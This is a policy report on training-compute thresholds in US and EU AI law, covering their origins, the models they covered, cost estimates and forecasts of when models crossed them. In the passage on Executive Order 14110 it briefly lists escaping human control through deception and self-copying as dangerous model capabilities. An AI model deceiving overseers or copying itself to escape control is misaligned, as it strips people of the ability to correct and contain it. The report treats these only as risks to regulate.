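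The number of users is a good guide to how many people an accident could affect. But it is little help in judging a model that someone steals before release, and nobody knows the number until the model is in use.

### Why parameter count fails

In 2022 parameter count looked like a reasonable substitute for compute. Wei and colleagues plotted their results against both and got curves of similar shape, because most developers trained every model in a series on the same amount of text, so doubling the parameters doubled the compute. Wei and colleagues warned that Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, broke this pattern.

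By early 2023, a legal threshold based on parameters could have picked out the wrong model:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | LLaMA-65B (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 65 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Above 100 billion parameters? | Yes | No |
| Above 4 × 10^23 FLOP? | No | Yes |

A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover GPT-3 but not LLaMA-65B, a newer and more capable model that used about 1.7 times as much compute. Chinchilla's results roughly indicate the difference in ability, because it was close to LLaMA-65B in both size and amount of training text and scored far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. The threshold would also exclude Llama 3 70B, which took about 20 times GPT-3's compute.

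The Korean reasoning study found the same problem among newer models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B did better than EXAONE3.5-32B, a model from the South Korean company LG with more than twice as many parameters. Alibaba had trained its model on three times as many tokens, which works out to about 1.3 times the compute.

Developers could also avoid a parameter threshold by removing some parameters after training, a method called pruning, which does not necessarily make the model less capable. A mixture-of-experts design, by contrast, can add many parameters without a matching gain in capability. A parameter threshold could therefore miss a capable model and cover a weaker one.

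Parameter count does have one advantage for open-weight models, which is that anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. To calculate the training compute, outsiders also need the number of training tokens, which the files do not show, so they have to rely on the developer's figure.

### Parameter counts after 2023

Parameter counts had grown enormously before regulators took an interest. Erdil traces the growth from 117 million in OpenAI's first GPT model to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If the trend had continued, leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by late 2024.

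Erdil estimated in December 2024 that leading language models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4. He put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. Both figures are guesses, and the one for Claude is especially rough. The open-weight models are firmer evidence. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, yet both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index combining many tests. A parameter threshold set just below GPT-4's reported size would have missed all four models.

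Erdil also points to synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Producing it takes compute, so a developer can use more compute on a model without adding parameters.

Erdil expected the decline to end, and gave an 80% chance that most leading models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. The forecast is hard to check because developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts. Among open-weight models, total parameter counts rose again, largely through mixture-of-experts designs.

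A model with more parameters can take less compute to train. Kimi K2 was released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025. By the commonly cited figures, it has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute was therefore about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has fewer than half as many parameters but took almost 13 times as much compute.

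Counting only active parameters would not solve the problem. Kimi K2 has half as many active parameters as LLaMA-65B but took more than five times the compute to train.

### A first filter

Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, want a compute threshold to act as a first filter that leaves out the great majority of models and triggers closer scrutiny of the rest. The main supporters of compute thresholds do not claim that the thresholds measure danger.

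Ideally, the law would limit the risk itself. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for such a rule. They recommend using compute to choose which models to examine and relying mainly on capability tests to decide what safety measures those models need.

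Under this approach, compute alone should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the authorities and testing the model. Heim and Koessler would also allow some early precautions, as long as developers could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

Regulators in other fields already use simple measures to decide when a fuller risk assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. In the EU, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users have to assess the wider risks they create.

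A compute threshold can include a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Later testing can correct the first mistake by showing that the model needs no further precautions, but the threshold gives nobody a reason to test a model that falls below it. Heim and Koessler therefore want most AI rules, including those on copyright, privacy and uses such as hiring, to apply regardless of compute. They also suggest combining compute with capability tests or user numbers if compute becomes a worse guide to risk, though capability tests could catch a dangerous model below the threshold only if someone had another reason to run them.

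## Where did the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds come from, and which models did they first cover?

In October 2023 the US government set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators settled on 10^25, about half of GPT-4's. US officials wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones, while the EU wanted to oversee the most capable models already available. Published accounts explain these aims, but none derives either number from a measured level of danger.

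### The proposals of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter did not specify an amount of compute, and OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, so another developer could not have worked out in advance whether a planned model would be covered by the pause.

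In the same month, Yonadav Shavit published a paper on how inspectors could verify compliance with limits on large training runs. He proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's records. He did not say where governments should set those limits.

In April, Matheny (2023) testified to the US Senate as president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended using the Defense Production Act, a law from the time of the Korean War, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. As examples of "large", he gave 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters.

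Matheny did not define a bit operation. US export rules for chips at the time multiplied the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If he meant the same, 10^27 bit operations would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or three times GPT-4's estimated compute. No known training run would then have been large enough to report, but his parameter limit for models covered GPT-3, which was almost three years old.

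Other proposals that spring and summer described a threshold without giving a figure. Pistillo and colleagues collected many of them. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing or registering models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Within ten days, OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft said compute might be the best option available.

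In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential paper on rules for the most capable models. They treated compute as one possible way to identify models that might be dangerous, and argued for licences only where the risk was highest and other rules looked inadequate. The same month, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of large models. They wanted its threshold set slightly above GPT-4's capabilities because GPT-4 had been such a large advance.

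At least two proposals in September 2023 used 10^26 as a threshold. The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI policy, suggested that the law prohibit development above this level. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested to a Senate subcommittee that developers at this level should have to protect their models against theft and let independent assessors examine them. Alstott, who worked at RAND and had previously worked at the White House, justified the figure by describing it as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

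Some campaigners wanted a much lower limit. The Campaign for AI Safety proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium at the same level. PaLM had passed that amount in April 2022.

| Date in 2023 | Proposal | Training compute | What would happen above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny | 10^27 bit operations | Developers report the run |
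| September | The Future Society | 10^26 FLOP | Ban on development |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | Security duties and independent assessment |
| 18 October | Campaign for AI Safety | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training |
| 31 October | Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | Moratorium |

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its subject was the "dual-use foundation model". The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined this as a model that:

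- learned from broad data, generally without people labelling it
- had "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- was useful in a wide range of contexts
- performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health.

Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, because anyone with access to a model can often remove them with a few hundred dollars' worth of further training. Paul Scharre gives this explanation in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

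A company planning a model cannot know whether the finished product will meet a definition based on performance. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, these numbers applied:

| What the rule covered | Threshold | What the government would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | Reports on training, security and test results |
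| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same reports |
| Computing clusters in a single data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |
| Foreign customers training models on US cloud services | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of that capacity | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |

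Developers had to report current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected both against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests, and until then companies had to share any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

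The order did not require companies to get government approval to train or release a model. Scharre notes that it also did not specify what officials would do if they judged a company's safety measures inadequate.

The parameter count in the definition made little practical difference to which models the general threshold covered, because any language model that crossed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would almost certainly have had tens of billions of parameters. A model with 20 billion parameters would have to process about 830 trillion tokens to reach that level, nearly three times Epoch AI's later estimate of all the usable public text written by people.

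The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because these models are more specialised and take less compute. Tim Fist, in CNAS's commentary, supported a separate threshold because he thought narrow biological models offered a fairly clear route to serious harm. He cited a paper about running a drug-discovery system in reverse, which appears to be a 2022 experiment in which a model proposed toxic chemicals. That model worked with small molecules, so a rule for models trained on biological sequences would not have covered it.

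Fist also calculated that a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 50,000 of the best AI chips of the time, five times the number Alstott had proposed. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 40 days to perform 10^26 operations. It would have around three times the capacity that OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4.

Fist pointed out a weakness in the cloud rule, which applied only when both the training run and the cluster were large enough. A foreign developer could avoid the report by renting a cluster with half the capacity and training for about 80 days instead of 40. This would not have helped a US developer, whose own duty to report depended only on the total number of operations.

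### Why 10^26?

The most direct explanation available is Scharre's report that officials said they had set the threshold to capture future systems but not existing ones. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to leaked information, and Scharre expected developers to reach the threshold soon.

A 2024 Associated Press story, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, gives a similar account. People who had drafted such rules told the AP that the number was an imperfect starting point for separating the best current models from the next generation. The story wrongly describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a million times the capacity at which companies had to report a cluster. California state senator Scott Wiener defended using the same number in his own bill, saying it excluded many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not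 cause critical harm.

Earlier White House policy had the same aim. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, many of which applied only to models more powerful than those already released. The order defined a similar boundary by a specific amount of compute.

RAND may have supplied the 10^26 figure. In 2024 a critical letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson described the organisation's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Alstott's testimony six weeks before the order used the same figure and gave a similar reason for it. But the Future Society also used 10^26 that month, so the figure was already circulating and the match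 doesn't prove that the White House got it from RAND.

The letter also claims that the order took up all six recommendations in a RAND official's testimony, apparently Alstott's. The order did address many of the same subjects, but it imposed weaker duties. Alstott wanted mandatory security measures for the largest models, and independent assessments that could delay a release. The order required developers only to report their own security measures and test results.

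Lennart Heim gave a fuller rationale in April 2024, in an early version of the paper by Heim and Koessler. He interpreted the choice of 10^26 as a judgement that no current model had capabilities of significant concern, even after allowing for later improvements. He estimated that fine-tuning and other techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model by the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, and advised regulators to leave a margin for this. The US threshold was only about five times GPT-4's compute, so it left little margin by that estimate. Heim did not expect these techniques to replace several generations of growth in compute.

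Heim also saw a practical advantage in a threshold slightly above the current models. A new generation usually takes about ten times the compute of the last. A developer who wanted to hide a training run of that size from cloud companies would have to split it among more than ten of them to keep each part below the threshold. Few cloud companies had enough chips, and splitting a run among so many would be slow and hard to conceal.

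### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots became popular, and based most of its rules on how people use an AI system. By 2023 the European Parliament also wanted duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The Commission then tried to revive a two-tier compromise, with basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter rules for only the most capable.

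Pistillo and colleagues infer from reports by the news site Euractiv that the negotiators may have started with a threshold above 10^26 FLOP for the second tier. By 7 December the threshold was 10^25 FLOP, and the negotiators reached agreement on the Act the following day. If the inference is right, the threshold fell by more than a factor of ten in under three weeks, from a level that no known model had reached to one that GPT-4 exceeded.

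Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

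A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not present such risks. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

When the Commission considers designating a model, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

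- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end-users

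Parameter count is therefore still one of several considerations in EU law. It also appears in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. This figure helps determine which models belong in the lower tier and has no direct bearing on systemic risk.

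### What is documented about the EU's choice

*Recital 111*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, explains why the Act uses compute but not why it sets the threshold at 10^25. It calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as initial. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

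That definition strongly suggests a threshold at or just below the leading models of the time. The Commission said in December 2023 that 10^25 captured the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Gemini. Heim took the number to reflect a judgement that such models needed oversight. This is a reasonable inference, but no published calculation shows why the negotiators preferred 10^25 to, say, 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25.

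The definition of high-impact capabilities also moves as the leading models improve, whereas the 10^25 threshold is fixed. Article 51 therefore lets the Commission amend the threshold and add other indicators in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler, in an early version of their paper, object to the mention of hardware. Better algorithms change what a model can learn from 10^25 operations, while better chips only make those operations cheaper.

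The two governments also counted compute differently. The EU total covers floating-point operations and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The US total covered integer operations as well, and the order did not specify which stages of training to include. Heim recommended that the EU count operations of any type, which would be more flexible and match the wording of the US order. He also recommended leaving out fine-tuning, because customers fine-tune the same model many times and each version might otherwise need a new report.

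### The thresholds as model sizes

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter converts each threshold into a model size. With D = 20N, the formula for training compute becomes:

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

The number of parameters is therefore the square root of C/120. For 10^25 FLOP this gives about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the model's size, a threshold ten times higher allows only about 3.2 times as many parameters.

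A much smaller model reaches the same threshold if the developer trains it on more text per parameter. The last column of the table uses 200 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Meta chose for Llama 3 70B in 2024.

| Training compute | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 29 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens |
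| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens | 91 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 290 billion parameters, 58 trillion tokens |

A dense model with 290 billion parameters could therefore reach either government's threshold, depending on how much text its developer trained it on. In 2023 the lower ratio of tokens to parameters was the better guide for large models, since none of the documented models at GPT-3's size or above had more than about 20 tokens per parameter.

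Even the compute-optimal model size is uncertain at 10^26 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues allowed a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale, which corresponds to models of roughly 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters.

### What it cost to cross them

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching each threshold in March 2024. He based his main estimate on NVIDIA's H100, then the company's latest chip, and added 50% for bugs and failed runs.

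| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips at $2 an hour, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| The same, with 50% added for bugs and failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Older A100 chips at $0.80 an hour, 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation | $12 million | $119 million |

These are favourable assumptions. An H100 works about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who did not use the 8-bit format would pay about twice as much. The 60% utilisation assumed for the A100 is also above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. At 40%, reaching 10^26 FLOP on A100s would cost about $180 million. All the figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

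Clark thought very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral had also spent more than $10 million training Mistral Large, released in February 2024. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when it wrote the law.

### Which models were above the thresholds at the end of 2023?

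Only a few models came close to either number. The table compares the largest with the two thresholds, using the compute figures given earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with the US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 5 times | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 2.1 times | 21% |
| Inflection-2 | about 10^25 (developer's figure) | about equal | 10% |
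| PaLM 2 | 7.3 × 10^24 (from press reports) | 73% | 7% |
| Falcon-180B | 3.76 × 10^24 (developer's figure) | 38% | 4% |
| PaLM | 2.53 × 10^24 (published figures) | 25% | 3% |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were probably above the EU threshold, though the estimated range for GPT-4's training compute extends slightly below it. Inflection-2 was too close to the threshold to classify, because Inflection AI gave only a rounded total and the law requires *more* than 10^25. GPT-4 Turbo may also have qualified, but OpenAI did not disclose its compute.

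For most of the negotiation, GPT-4 was the only model that outsiders could place above 10^25 with any confidence. Inflection AI announced its model in late November, and Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December, two days before the agreement.

No publicly known model was above 10^26. The top of the interval for GPT-4 is less than half that. Gemini Ultra was closer, and would have reached the threshold if its true compute was twice the estimate. In April 2024, Heim still knew of no general model above the US threshold, though he thought one biological model had passed 10^23. This was probably xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, which by the commonly cited figures has 100 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

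Neither set of duties was fully in force at the end of 2023. The Commerce Department had 90 days from the order to start requiring reports, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models would not apply until August 2025.

### Oversight at the frontier and just above it

A threshold set at the level of the leading models imposes duties on systems that people already use, and lets a regulator learn from them. The British government took this approach when it hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. As Pistillo and colleagues note, the government's definition of "frontier AI" included models that matched the best ones at the time, and the government accepted that this covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The drawback is that some developers face duties for models that may turn out to be harmless.

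A threshold just above the leading models avoids that drawback at first. It suits a government that thinks existing models are acceptable but wants warning of what comes next. But if the government is wrong about existing models, the threshold exempts the most capable ones from the start.

The EU imposed heavier duties than the US, even though its lower threshold covers more models. Developers above the EU threshold have to assess and reduce risks, whereas companies above the US threshold only had to report what they were doing. The EU softens this with a right of rebuttal, which lets a developer contest the classification before the heavier duties apply to a model that does not need them.

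The US duty also began earlier in a model's development, because it applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a model of the relevant kind. A company planning a run of 10^26 operations would have had to report it before training began. Some companies may therefore have had plans to report in 2023, even though no model above the threshold was publicly known.

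## How soon did growth carry models past the thresholds?

At the end of 2023, no known model had reached the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the usual rate of growth, a model would have passed it in about mid-2024. The first publicly known model to pass it, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, with estimated compute of 3.5 times the threshold.

### The crossing-time formula

Suppose the largest training run so far used C operations and the record grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the record will be C × g^t. Setting that equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives the time until a model crosses the threshold:

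t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the threshold is ten times the record and growth is fourfold a year, t is 2.303 / 1.386 = 1.66 years, or 20 months.

| Threshold compared with the record | Time to cross at 4 times a year | Time to cross at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 34 months |

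Each tenfold increase in the threshold delays the crossing by only 17 to 20 months. If C is twice the true record, the crossing comes only five or six months later than estimated.

PaLM, released in April 2022, was trained with 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If training compute grew fourfold each year, a model should have crossed the threshold around April 2023. GPT-4 came out a month earlier, in March 2023, with about twice the threshold's compute.

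### What the formula gave at the end of 2023

Gemini Ultra's estimated compute was half of 10^26, so the formula puts the crossing about half a year after its release. Starting from earlier models gives similar dates:

| Starting model | Release | Training compute | 10^26 crossed at 4 times a year | 10^26 crossed at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | July 2024 | December 2023 |
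| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | April 2024 | March 2024 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | June 2024 | May 2024 |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are both uncertain, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. If growth was fourfold a year, the crossing could have come anywhere from October 2023 to the start of 2025, based on the ends of GPT-4's 90% interval.

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, and the projection came close for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For December 2023, growth of four times a year gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of five times gives 8 × 10^25, while Gemini Ultra's estimated compute was 5 × 10^25. The training compute of the largest models at individual companies had grown at similar rates, about five times a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and seven at Meta, though the uncertainty intervals were wide.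 Epoch AI expected growth to continue at four to five times a year unless new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs changed it.

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues forecast that if compute kept quadrupling every year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024. By 2026, they would use more than 1,000 times as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP model, or more than 10^27 FLOP.

### The first models above 10^26

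The forecast for 2024 was wrong by about seven weeks, judging by release dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26. Grok 3 was released about eight months after the date the formula gives when starting from Gemini Ultra, and four weeks after President Trump revoked the order containing the US threshold.

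The delay occurred because, for 14 months, nobody released a model known to have used more compute than Gemini Ultra. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the highest estimate for a 2024 model is 3.8 × 10^25, shared by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times as much as Gemini Ultra. That put the record back on trend, since growth of four to five times a year from Gemini Ultra would have reached between 2.6 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP by then.

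The formula treats growth as a smooth curve, but records come in jumps, when a company finishes a much larger computing cluster and trains a model on it. Months can therefore pass after the curve crosses a threshold before any model does, and the first model to cross it may be far above it.

### GPT-4.5 may have passed 10^26 in the summer of 2024

Release dates also lag behind training. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024. It estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, these ranges give a training total of between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

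A run on that scale would have passed 10^26 between four and eleven weeks after it began, so in early or mid-summer 2024 if it started in May. That is very close to the date from the formula, though the two dates aren't quite comparable because the formula started from the release dates of earlier models, which had also finished training months before release. The timing does mean that the US reporting duty may have applied to a training run in 2024, while the order was still in force, even though the public knew of no such model.

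OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's compute, and published estimates have changed considerably. In mid-2025 Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's test scores, which would put it below 10^26. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news report on the release, suggested that GPT-4.5 used perhaps ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, based on OpenAI's remark about what each new order of magnitude brings. Ten times the estimate for GPT-4o would be 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces part of Epoch AI's database, lists GPT-4.5 at 10^26.6, or about 4 × 10^26.

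| Basis for the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips and training time, at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Ten times GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Later entry in Epoch AI's data | about 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The estimate from test scores was probably too low, because the method assumes typical efficiency and GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute.

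Grok 4, released in July 2025, raised the record to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than 50% more than Grok 3. Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Even if the estimates for both Grok models were two or three times too high, both models would still be above the 10^26 threshold.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5 would have needed around 2 × 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but the copy of Epoch AI's data in *Power & grid demand* lists it at 10^25.8 FLOP (about 6 × 10^25), roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute.

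Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning, which from about September 2024 let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test.

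OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. The methods needed many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that influenced the decision.

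Chips were the other constraint. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' requests and run experiments. Josh You considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because a company would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year. A hundredfold increase every three years, or about 4.6 times a year, might be feasible and would match the long-term trend for the largest models.

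OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing while its main model shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of this went on experiments, which don't count toward a threshold on the compute used to train a single model.

GPT-5 was above the EU's threshold but would have fallen below the US one, even though it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. The crossing-time formula describes only the largest models, so regulators can't use it to predict when the best ones will pass a threshold.

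### What is known about the models of 2026

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon take a large share of total compute. Further growth would then require larger runs overall. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no published estimate of its training compute, so the prediction can't be checked. That month Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

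By then Grok 4 had held the record for 14 months. Gemini Ultra had held it for just as long before Grok 3 broke it, so a gap of that length is weak evidence that growth has stopped.

The only figures for 2026 models are informal guesses on LessWrong, an online forum. A discussion under the title *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model nicknamed "Spud". The calculation starts with a 300-megawatt data centre, enough for about 200,000 H100s. With 8-bit numbers these chips could perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Three months at 40% utilisation gives:

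(4 × 10^20 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (about 7.9 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, also gives 1.3 × 10^27 and attributes it to "probably Mythos 5" and possibly GPT-5.5. The match suggests that both discussions used the same calculation, so the second adds little support. The calculation shows what a company could have done with a plausible cluster, but it includes no evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI did. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would do only half as much computation in the same time, barely more than Grok 4's total.

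Still, a run of 10^27 FLOP had become physically possible. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated in December that the largest AI data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. That is at least 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the whole site could have reached 10^27 in about ten weeks. You (2025) had estimated that no new pre-training run of that size would appear until 2027. If the forum's guess is right, that estimate was too cautious, and the record in spring 2026 almost exactly matched fourfold annual growth from Gemini Ultra.

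### How many models passed 10^25

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered a handful of models when negotiators agreed on it. In the latest full count available, from mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, only four of which dated from 2023. Another 22 models were probably below it, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

Epoch AI found the models by reviewing releases from companies with enough chips to train them and by checking leaderboards for anything that scored as well as a model known to be above 10^25. It counted each base model once, however many fine-tuned versions its developer or others released.

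The evidence for the individual models varies a great deal:

| Quality of the estimate | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3, Inflection-2 |
| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Mistral Large |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the video model Sora |

Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because they performed better than models near the threshold and came from companies with plenty of chips. Six other models, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so any of them could be below the threshold if its estimate is slightly too high.

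Estimates from test scores are especially risky this close to a threshold. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

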